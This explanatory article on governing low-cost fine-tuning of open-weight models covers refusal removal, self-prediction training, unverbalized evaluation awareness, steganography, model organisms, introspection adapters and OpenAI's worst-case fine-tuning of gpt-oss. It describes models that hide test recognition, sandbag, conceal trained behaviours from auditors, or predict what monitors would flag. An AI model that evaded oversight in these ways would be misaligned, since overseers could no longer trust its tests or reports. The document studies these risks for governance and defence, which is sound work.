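# Governing low-cost fine-tuning experiments that raise dangerous capabilities in open models

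## Background: fine-tuning, open models and dual-use research

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a small, chosen set of data or tasks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor can fine-tune such a model. Safety researchers do this to strengthen abilities they want to study. Some of those abilities, such as predicting its own behaviour or recognising when it is being tested, could also make a model harder to supervise. Biologists have faced a similar problem for decades, and review committees assess some of their riskier experiments before they begin. AI researchers usually decide for themselves whether to run experiments of this sort, and whether that should change is an open question in AI governance.

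### What a download contains

A language model consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, and the final weights are saved in a file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by national governments, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

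Fine-tuning starts from that file and applies the same kind of adjustment using far less data. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in the file. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small add-on. For example, if one of the model's tables of weights, W, has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin tables, B with 5,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 5,000 columns, and the model then computes with W + BA. The product BA has the same shape as W, but training adjusts only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W holds. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) note in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000 with no apparent loss of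 performance.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who uses it and for what (Hadley, *Guardrails Under Test*, 2026). In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which the company cannot roll back. The paper reports that gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month.

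The maker of an open model can't see changes to a downloaded copy because they happen on somebody else's computer. The user can train the copy, save the altered file and upload it under a new name without touching the maker's servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list this loss of visibility first among misuse risks. Their view carries some weight because several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. They also note that the largest open models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Experiments that need only a few GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) therefore mostly involve small and medium-sized models.

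### Three changes that people confuse

Fine-tuning a model to make it dangerous can mean at least three different operations, and a rule written for one of them will work badly when applied to the others.

Removing refusals is the best-known way to make an open model more dangerous through fine-tuning. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a short fine-tuning run can undo that training. The model doesn't need to learn anything new, because it could already do what it was trained to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove refusals. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

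Adding a hazardous skill is harder than removing refusals. If a developer has kept the biology of dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data, removing refusals unlocks very little, and a would-be misuser has to train the model on the missing knowledge. The filtering studies that Casper and colleagues review support this distinction. Removing a whole scientific field from the training data tended to give protection that survived later tampering, although one attempt, on gpt-oss, failed. Filtering aimed at simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal did not give lasting protection.

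Other relevant capabilities are general abilities that don't belong to any hazardous subject, such as self-prediction, situational awareness and steganography. The worry is that they could prevent overseers from seeing what a model does, even though they don't give anyone instructions for causing harm.

Self-prediction is a model's ability to say correctly how it will behave or what it knows. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, test a simple form of it. They ask a model a trivia question, such as which city David Soul comes from, and ask it in a separate conversation whether it knows the answer. A model that does this well can warn its users before it makes something up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites attempts to train this skill that go back to GPT-3. Predicting behaviour is harder, and *Strangers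 to Themselves* (2026) describes LoRA training on a model's own measured behaviour as one way to teach it. Self-prediction could also make oversight harder, though this risk is easier to argue for than to demonstrate. A model that can predict its own answers might also predict which ones a monitor would flag, and avoid giving them.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. In one task from *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for such abilities, a model must judge whether it is in training, under evaluation or in ordinary use. Developers rely partly on tests to decide whether to release a model, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. Researchers therefore want to know how often models recognise tests, but they cannot rely on models to mention it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that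 tests models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that a model's silence is weak evidence that it has not recognised a test. It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. In some experiments the paper cites, altering a model's awareness of the test changed its safety-relevant behaviour, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

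Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. A model might write an unremarkable meeting summary that also carries an instruction, unnoticed by human readers, for another copy of the same model. Much of AI oversight consists of reading what models write, so an undetected message could lead overseers to believe that nothing was wrong. Researchers therefore need to know whether models can hide messages this way and whether a detector would catch them.

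### Terms from the life sciences

People who write about AI have borrowed much of their vocabulary for such cases from biology. Dual-use research can serve a good purpose but can also help somebody do harm. Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is the narrower class of legitimate research whose results somebody could misuse directly to do serious harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Only a small part of it is dangerous, and US policy now bars federal funding for a defined dangerous class while leaving other work to risk-based oversight, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) records.

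An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In fine-tuning, that information is usually a recipe: the data, the settings and the knowledge that the method works. Anyone with the recipe and a copy of the original model can make the altered model themselves. Marginal risk is the risk an experiment or release adds to what people can already do without it. Another method of removing refusals adds almost no risk when thousands of models without them can already be downloaded, but the first cheap method of giving a model a new ability could add a lot.

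Applying these terms to AI takes some care. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) applied categories from the US advisory board on biosecurity to language models and concluded that research on such models counts as DURC, but rejected the idea that this called for a ban. However, a category that covers a whole field doesn't help reviewers distinguish between projects within it.

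In 2023, Chan and colleagues focused more narrowly on the falling price of fine-tuning and its effect on hazard, meaning how severe and how common the sources of harm are. For example, a small group may already want to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning would not change what the group hopes to gain, but it might make the attack easier, since a fine-tuned model could coach the group through the difficult parts. It also helps the states that monitor such groups and try to stop them. Chan and colleagues judged that it helps the attackers more, so more of them would find an attempt worthwhile. They acknowledged that the models of the day did not seem helpful for chemical attacks, and that they were very uncertain whether attackers would benefit more than defenders.

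They also worried that evaluators would struggle to keep up with the number of models. If many people can share the cost of training, or combine models they have fine-tuned separately, more models will need evaluation. Good evaluation takes experts, time and money, and some of the makers will be anonymous. Only this half of the argument applies to self-prediction and situational awareness, because neither ability teaches anybody to make a weapon.

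Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the low price of fine-tuning also lets poorly funded academics study how models work. One such study, which depended on fine-tuning, found that a model trained on the statement "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. AISI, a government body, says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to a model's weights, but that releasing the weights openly rules out many of the measures closed developers use to detect and disrupt misuse.

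### Building a trait nobody wants

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk, asked *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* The writer, who was "highly uncertain and fairly confused", distinguished ordinary AI capabilities, which are things people want systems to do, from gain of function, meaning "things that no sane person wants them to do". The writer's example of gain of function was a system knowing whether it is deployed in the real world, a case of situational awareness.

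Unless someone builds a model with such a trait, researchers can't test a proposed safeguard before it is first needed, or check that a detector for the trait works. Building one may require precautions. The post suggested possible limits on the kind of system used, perhaps to the point of treating anything more complex than a toy grid-world as suspect. It also raised the possibility that code posted online would end up in the training data of later, more capable models.

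One reply objected to the analogy. In biology, the commenter wrote, "gain-of-function" covers specific functions (causing disease, spreading and infecting new hosts), so a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin does not count. The commenter said people in AI should also ask which functions are dangerous to develop, and proposed one, finding zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers do not yet know about. Biologists often use the term more broadly, but a list of harmful functions can still separate the experiments that need review from those that do not, which the term alone cannot do. AI needs its own list because disease and host range have no direct counterpart in a language model.

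That list is harder to draw up than the reply suggests. A test of what "no sane person wants" would catch concealing messages from overseers but miss self-prediction, which plenty of people want because it makes a model more reliable about the limits of its knowledge.

Researchers have meanwhile deliberately trained models to have some of these worrying traits so that they can study them. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters to put an agreed sign in its answers when it recognised a test, and to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. They needed the sign to know when the model had recognised a test, so that they could check whether tools that read a model's internal activity detected it. They tried three families of these tools, and none identified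 the recognition reliably, even though the set-up was easy in several respects.

A model organism is useful only to the extent that it resembles the models people use. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published organisms and found that they kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for the naturalness of its reasoning. Another training method recovered much of the loss, and at least one detection tool did better on the organisms that had stayed closer to the original. A tool's failure on an organism may therefore be partly due to the organism's differences from the original model.

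Fine-tuning can be cheap because it can require very little data. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) shifted models towards antisocial behaviour by fine-tuning them on as few as 36 items from psychological questionnaires.

The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, in which researchers at Anthropic made the case for the method, also addressed the objection that such work creates models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. The researchers replied that the models of the time were too weak to cause serious harm, and that the danger stayed limited as long as nobody released the organisms publicly. The first point is weaker now because models have improved enormously. The second holds only if researchers keep their organisms private, and not all do. Wang and colleagues put the data and saved weights of their newest organisms online,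 though the traits in question, demographic biases in medical reasoning, are very different from the deception that worried Anthropic's team.

### Where control could sit

*Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, a forum note that its writer did not yet endorse, compares the risks of accidents and malicious use in AI and biology. A pathogen can escape a laboratory by accident, whereas a risky AI component does harm only after somebody deliberately installs it. The note therefore rates accidents as less likely in AI than in biology, and malicious use as the stronger concern once the component is public. This shifts attention from laboratory containment to the decisions people make about an experiment, and someone else could have a say in those decisions at three points.

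Before an experiment begins, a reviewer can read the plan and ask which ability the training will strengthen, in which model and for what purpose. At this stage, the experiment hasn't yet produced anything that could spread. But the reviewer has to rely on predictions, and a researcher working alone on a downloaded model can skip the review without anybody noticing.

Before publication, the reviewer has the results and can judge what the training did. The decision is then whether to publish the paper, the code and the training data, or only some of them, and who should see them first.

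The weight-release decision is whether to give other people the altered model or its LoRA add-on. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer gives partial access first and watches for unexpected uses. The developer can still change course until full release. Withholding the weights gives little protection if the paper already contains a recipe that a stranger can repeat in a few GPU-hours.

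## Training open models to know themselves, 2026

In 2026 several research groups trained downloadable models to answer questions about themselves, and most of the groups put their code online. Whether such work needs review depends partly on what abilities the training produces. Some abilities are dangerous on their own, because a model or its user could do serious harm with them. Others are precursors, which do little harm alone but are needed for a dangerous ability or make one easier to build. Many abilities are neither, and reviewers who can't distinguish these cases will either approve everything or delay a lot of harmless work.

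### Knowing which questions it can answer

The narrowest of these experiments taught small models to tell which trivia questions they could answer. Park and colleagues kept the trivia question and the question about knowledge in separate conversations so that the model could not simply vouch for a reply it had just given. They then rewarded it for the combination of the two replies:

| | Model says it knows | Model says it doesn't know |
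|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong answer | 0 points | 1 point |

The model earns one point for a correct answer and one for describing its own knowledge accurately. The point for correctness is needed because, when the researchers left it out, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question. This made it useless, even though its reports about itself matched its performance.

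Ordinary fine-tuning works on one reply at a time, so it can't easily reward a match between two separate conversations. Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead. At each of 750 steps, they made 32 copies of the model, added small random changes to each copy's weights, scored the copies with the table above, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better scorers. Unlike LoRA, this method can change every weight in the model.

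Measuring the result required a score that a model can't raise just by expressing more confidence. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and claimed to know 96.3% of the answers. Its claims matched its performance 90.7% of the time, less than the 92.7% it would have reached by claiming to know every answer.

Psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime) to avoid this. It compares two proportions. The hit rate is how often the model says it knows when its answer is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says so when its answer is wrong. The formula is

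d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. A model that claims knowledge equally often whether it is right or wrong scores 0, however confident it sounds. Park and colleagues treat a score of about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

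Their percentages for Qwen2.5 1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 429 | 419 |
| Correct answers the model says it knows | 250 | 243 |
| Wrong answers | 571 | 581 |
| Wrong answers the model says it knows | 288 | 136 |
| Hit rate | 0.583 | 0.581 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.504 | 0.234 |
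| d′ | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Before training, the two proportions become 0.21 and 0.01 on the bell curve, a difference of 0.20. After training, they become 0.20 and −0.73, a difference of 0.93. The hit rate barely changed, so almost all of the improvement comes from the questions the model gets wrong, where it claimed knowledge half the time before training and less than a quarter of the time after.

On this one measure, a very small model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), and surpassed Gemini 3 Flash (0.68). Those three models still knew more, each answering at least 85% of the questions correctly, about twice the small model's rate. The same training raised Google's Gemma 3 4B from 0.04 to 0.92 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B from 0.20 to 0.89.

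To test whether the model had only learned which topics it usually gets wrong, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B a set of invented facts, then trained its self-knowledge only on real trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts still rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The score reached only 0.29 on questions in Chinese and 0.22 on school science questions that need some reasoning. The training seems to have improved the model's self-knowledge itself, mostly for simple factual recall.

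Park and colleagues warn that a model with a good grasp of its own knowledge might help somebody "orchestrate more sophisticated forms of deception", although in their conference checklist they marked the question about safeguards for high-risk releases as not applicable. The worry has some logic, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. But they didn't measure deception, and a model that admits it can't name David Soul's home town is at most a remote precursor to a skilled manipulator.

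### What a run costs

The run on Qwen2.5 1.5B took 3 hours, 47 minutes and 39 seconds on two A100s, which are Nvidia graphics processors for data centres. That is about 7.6 GPU-hours. If renting one A100 is assumed to cost $2 an hour, the run costs about $15, and at $5 an hour it costs about $38. The total stays under $100 at any hourly rent below $13.

Park and colleagues also tried two standard forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Both methods cost more and did worse. One took about 12 GPU-hours and reached a d′ of 0.31, while the other took about 33 and reached 0.70. Even the more expensive one would cost about $65 at $2 per GPU-hour.

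These sums leave out the failed attempts, the search for good settings and the researchers' time. Someone repeating the result can skip most of that, because the paper gives the settings and the code is public. Review before publication could therefore matter more than the price of a single run suggests, since copying the method takes much less work than discovering it. The largest model in this study had 14 billion parameters, and larger models cost more to train.

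The low price also makes the experiment hard to notice. A laboratory has to ask someone for $10 million to spend on computing, and a reviewer can be involved at that point, whereas a student can spend $15 without asking anyone. The student's run also falls far below the computing thresholds in AI laws. The resulting weight changes may be small enough to share easily. When Park and colleagues applied only the largest tenth of the changes to the original model, d′ still rose to 0.75, about three-quarters of the full gain.

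### Predicting its own behaviour

The worry about models evading their monitors mostly concerns whether models can predict their own behavior, which is different from knowing facts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduced a set of tests for this ability. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. The researchers then added a short misleading statement to the prompt, and the model's answer changed to 622 in nine of ten attempts. When they asked it separately whether that edit would change its answer, it said no.

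Five of the nine types of task concern changes to the prompt: whether a given edit will alter the model's answer, how likely it is to do so, which of three edits would have the most effect, which part of the prompt matters most, and what edit the model would write to change the answer. Two concern what the model will write, either the whole output or how often some feature will appear in it. In the last two, the model estimates its chance of being correct and recalls how confident it was.

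Simple accuracy would mislead here as well. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which uses how often the model does each thing but no information about the particular example. A skill of 0 means the model does no better than this dummy, and 1 is the maximum. The best of the 18 models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only 0.147.

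To train the skill, they took prompts from roughly 100 public datasets and had a second model propose edits to them. The model in training answered the original and edited versions, and its actual behaviour became the correct answer to the question about itself. They then trained LoRA add-ons with reinforcement learning on three open-weight models:

| Model | Skill before | Skill after | Share of raw-score gain due to better self-prediction |
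|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

The last column matters because part of the improvement has nothing to do with self-knowledge. A model scores badly if a program can't read its reply. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B often reached its length limit without giving an answer, and it learned to finish during training. For two of the three models, more than half of the gain in raw score came from giving more answers that the program could read. The third model's overall gain was tiny.

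It is also unclear whether the models learned about themselves in particular. If they had, each should predict its own behaviour better than another model could. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B passed this test against each other, but a Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whose behaviour it is predicting.

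The paper's ethics statement calls self-modeling "potentially dual-use". It gives the example of a model explaining why it refused a harmful request, which could help an auditor understand the refusal or help an attacker design a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals). One of the nine tasks already comes close to this, because a model that can write an edit to change its own answer can write a jailbreak against itself when that answer is a refusal. All three models scored above 0.49 on that task before training, and training raised their scores by 0.07 to 0.10. The scores are high partly because the dummy predictor gets zero on this task, so they shouldn't be compared with the overall averages in the table.

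A second exercise in the study relates to the worry about monitoring, because it gives the model practice at predicting an overseer's judgement. The researchers took longer conversations that tested for behaviours such as self-preservation, changed something partway through, and trained the model to predict the score an AI judge would give its conduct after the change. Training on this exercise alone improved two of the three models' results on the main tests but worsened Qwen3-8B's.

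Self-modeling is therefore a more plausible precursor than knowledge of trivia, though still at a low level. The preliminary trials in which auditors used the self-reports found only small effects. The jailbreak risk adds little for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their refusals by fine-tuning. It would matter more if a trained open model could predict how to get past a closed model's refusals, but the comparisons between models covered only open ones.

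Zeng and colleagues released both the tests and the training code. They say this lets others measure how much further the skill can improve "before it is safe to lean on". The tests alone would be enough to track the skill in new models, but finding out how far training can improve it requires a training method. Their reason therefore holds up, but anyone can also use the code to improve the skill for other purposes.

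### Training changes what the model has to predict

A month later, *Strangers to Themselves* gave reason to doubt that such training produces much self-knowledge. The researchers measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests. In one set, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer for each school or university subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

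When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. When they were given the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24. But answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to answer questions about themselves from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. They also described themselves more favourably, giving lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general on tests where a high rate is harmful.

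The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models on records of their own behaviour, including how readily each one agreed with statements, and this helped the models describe themselves. But the same weights produce a model's self-description and its behaviour, so training the description can also change the behaviour. For example, if a model that agrees 60% of the time learns to say so, but the training also lowers its agreement to 40%, its self-description is no longer accurate. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed about five times as much during training as that of Gemma-4-31B, which hardly changed.

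Gains on other tests could mislead for a related reason. After training, Llama's self-reports about discrimination in its decisions improved by 0.22, but a prediction of its behavior based only on how other models behave also improved, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent progress came from Llama becoming more typical and therefore easier to predict.

The contrast was clearest when the researchers trained models on single prompts to predict small facts about their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. Yet the models' ability to describe how they tend to behave across many situations hardly changed, with Llama's correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers hypothesize that features of the next reply may already exist in the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect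 them to an answer. A tendency across hundreds of situations would not be present in the activity for any single prompt, so training would have no such feature to use.

These findings fit with those of Zeng and colleagues better than they first seem to. Zeng and colleagues tested each trained model against its own new behaviour, and updating the answers during training to allow for drift made no significant difference. Most of their tasks also involve predictions about a particular prompt, the kind that training improves.

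To evade oversight over a long period, a model would need to know how it tends to act in situations it has not yet met, and the training failed to teach this. On the evidence so far, the trained models have no dangerous capability, and their gains are too narrow to be much of a precursor to one. That conclusion could change, since the researchers tried only a few training methods on four models. If a model can predict itself fairly well from general knowledge of AI assistants, it may also be able to use that knowledge to predict what monitors will flag. Restricting experiments on self-prediction would not prevent this, because the knowledge comes from ordinary training.

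Training a model to describe itself may also unintentionally change how often it gives in to pressure or agrees with users. Safety tests on the original model are then weaker evidence about the new one, so anyone who shares the altered model ought to repeat them.

### What the training is good for

After training by Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B was wrong on 36% of the questions it indicated it could answer correctly, down from 54%. The rate for the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 54% to 30%. These error rates are still high, but in everyday use, someone who first asks whether the model can answer a question gets more reliable guidance than before.

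This benefit is related to calibration but different from it, though people often describe it that way. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is right 80% of the time but always says it is 99% sure, teaching it to say 80% every time makes it well calibrated, but it still can't tell which of its answers are wrong. When Park and colleagues tried an existing calibration method on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average calibration error fell from 80.4% to 7.8%, but d′ rose only to 0.43.

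A reviewer can therefore ask whether a project needs a model that can pick out its own wrong answers, or only one that gives honest confidence levels. The first goal requires training the ability itself, but an existing method can achieve the second with a much smaller increase in self-knowledge. For trivia, the risk is so slight that the choice hardly matters, but the question would be worth asking about a riskier skill.

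A larger benefit may lie in auditing. Fine-tuning can give a model a hidden behaviour, on purpose or by accident, and an auditor may not know what to look for. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such models describe what they had learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when a user asks for help with spelling. They then trained a single LoRA add-on that, when attached to any of these versions, led it to state its behaviour in plain words. They hoped the add-on would also work on models it had not been trained on.

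The add-on worked fairly well on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have concerning behaviours and not to confess them. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads a model's internal activity. The investigator had ten guesses per model with every method, so 59% is less impressive than it sounds. Shenoy and colleagues also built nine models that answered harmful requests if the user wrote them in code. The add-on exposed the missing refusals at least once in seven of the nine, but it never mentioned the code.

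The add-on's main weakness is false alarms. When the researchers attached it to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, it tended to report some anyway. On two models that the UK's AISI had helped train to deliberately underperform on tests, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of its replies. It also did so in 16% of its replies about other misbehaving models that weren't underperforming. An auditor can use the add-on's reports to decide what to investigate, but not as proof of misbehaviour.

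The add-on seems to bring out an ability the model already has. A far smaller version, attached to only one layer of the model, achieved 69% of the full version's performance. If so, the training adds less new ability than its results suggest, but someone with the right data may need very little effort to bring the ability out. Most of the effort here went into collecting that data, because the researchers had to build and train all the example models first.

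A model that discloses its hidden behaviour on request is easier to oversee, so this result doesn't look like a dangerous capability or a precursor to one. But someone who plants a hidden behaviour could use the add-on to check whether an auditor would find it, much as a virus writer can test a virus against antivirus software before spreading it. Shenoy and colleagues released the add-ons, the example models and the training data, and wrote in their impact statement that the work has no particularly salient negative consequences. Four months later, Zeng and colleagues called a weaker form of self-report potentially dual-use. The two papers share an author and came out of the same fellowship programme at Anthropic. If such closely connected researchers describe similar risks so differently, their own impact statements are an unreliable basis for deciding which projects need further review.

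### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Situational awareness is closer to what overseers fear. Since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, developers would like a tool that detects this in its internal activity. But nobody can check such a tool without knowing, for each prompt, whether the model took it for a test. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle this, since the question may prompt a thought it didn't have at the time. Knowing where the prompt came from doesn't settle it either, because a model may treat a test question as an ordinary request, and ordinary users sometimes write things that look like tests. Donnelly and colleagues built their model organism in November 2026 to supply this information through the agreed sign in its answers.

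The sign did appear to depend on what the model took its situation to be. On a set of standard exam questions, 99.7% of its answers carried the sign. When the researchers told the model it was not being evaluated, the figure fell to 0.1%. They then scored the detection tools on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four sets of prompts, the best versions of the three kinds of tool had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63. These scores are better than guessing, but too low for a developer to rely on when deciding whether to trust a safety test.

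The organism is a more direct precursor to dangerous capabilities than anything in the self-prediction studies, but it would be poor at deception. It has two parts of a worrying combination, since it recognises some tests and rarely mentions them in its reasoning. The original model could already recognise tests, as it often remarked on exam-style questions, and the researchers made it mostly stop mentioning them. The organism lacks a third part, which is a tendency to behave well only while the test lasts. It is also poor at spotting the tests that matter most for safety. On one set of harmful requests that researchers use to test refusals, only 5% of its answers carried the sign, though this rose to 94% when they told it that it was being evaluated. Steganography is different because hiding a message from an overseer is the ability itself, not just a possible later use of it.

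The best argument for building such models is that the detection tools failed. All three kinds were serious candidates for detecting silent recognition, so a developer might have relied on one of them. In an earlier exercise by AISI and others, one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to find them, but ten detection methods failed to do so reliably. Discovering such failures is very useful if it happens before a real model with the same trait appears.

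Model organisms can also be used to build defences. To train their add-on, Shenoy and colleagues needed hundreds of models whose hidden behaviours they already knew. Some of those behaviours were harmless, such as mentioning tidal pools in every conversation, but others were harmful, such as playing down fire risks. A rule against deliberately giving models bad traits would have blocked the harmful models and so removed some of the training examples the add-on needed.

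A model organism may still differ from a model that acquired its trait naturally. Donnelly and colleagues built only one, from a single base model, and its recognition is not completely hidden because of the sign. This made the tools' task easier, which strengthens the finding that they fail. If they had succeeded, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

Whether to share model organisms is a harder question than whether to build them. Keeping them private limits the danger, but research groups need access to them to check each other's tools. Three of the four groups of models on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on came from earlier studies, and the comparison with rival methods was possible only because everyone could investigate the same 56 models. Not every organism has to be publicly downloadable, however. If one hides what it has recognised, sharing it only with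 named laboratories would preserve most of the benefit.

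## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, 2025

In 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in hacking and in the biology of weapons, to learn what an adversary could do with the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It deliberately trained dangerous abilities, whereas the self-prediction studies strengthened abilities that are at most remote steps towards harm. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is poor evidence about a version that somebody else has retrained.

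### Playing the adversary

The researchers assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. These resources far exceed those used in the $15 run on Qwen2.5 1.5B. If such an adversary can't make the model dangerous, a student with one graphics processor almost certainly can't either. If the test had produced a dangerous model, however, it would not have shown how many people could repeat the result.

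The training had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. The second was meant to add skill in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They skipped a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after fine-tuning.

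OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the test. The first was whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's risk policy. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The second question was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

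The main comparison for the first question was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The main comparison for the second was a set of three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Neither comparison had a pass mark that was enough to decide the release. Wallace and colleagues describe that decision as a broader judgement that also took account of likely threats and available safeguards.

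### Better at biology, hardly better at hacking

OpenAI's four main biology tests gave these results for the fine-tuned model:

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
| Know-how that people usually learn from colleagues or by experience | 80% | Worse | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
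| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Better than all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On questions that required long written answers, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts. Although well equipped, the team mostly gained access to what the model already knew and helped it look up the rest. The team also built extra training data to teach the model to debug laboratory procedures, but the model still could not do this as well as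 a good scientist.

The training improved the model's cybersecurity performance very little. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's. None of the models could complete an attack unaided in any of five simulated networks. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That might be practical on a private copy of some software, but it would attract attention on a live system.

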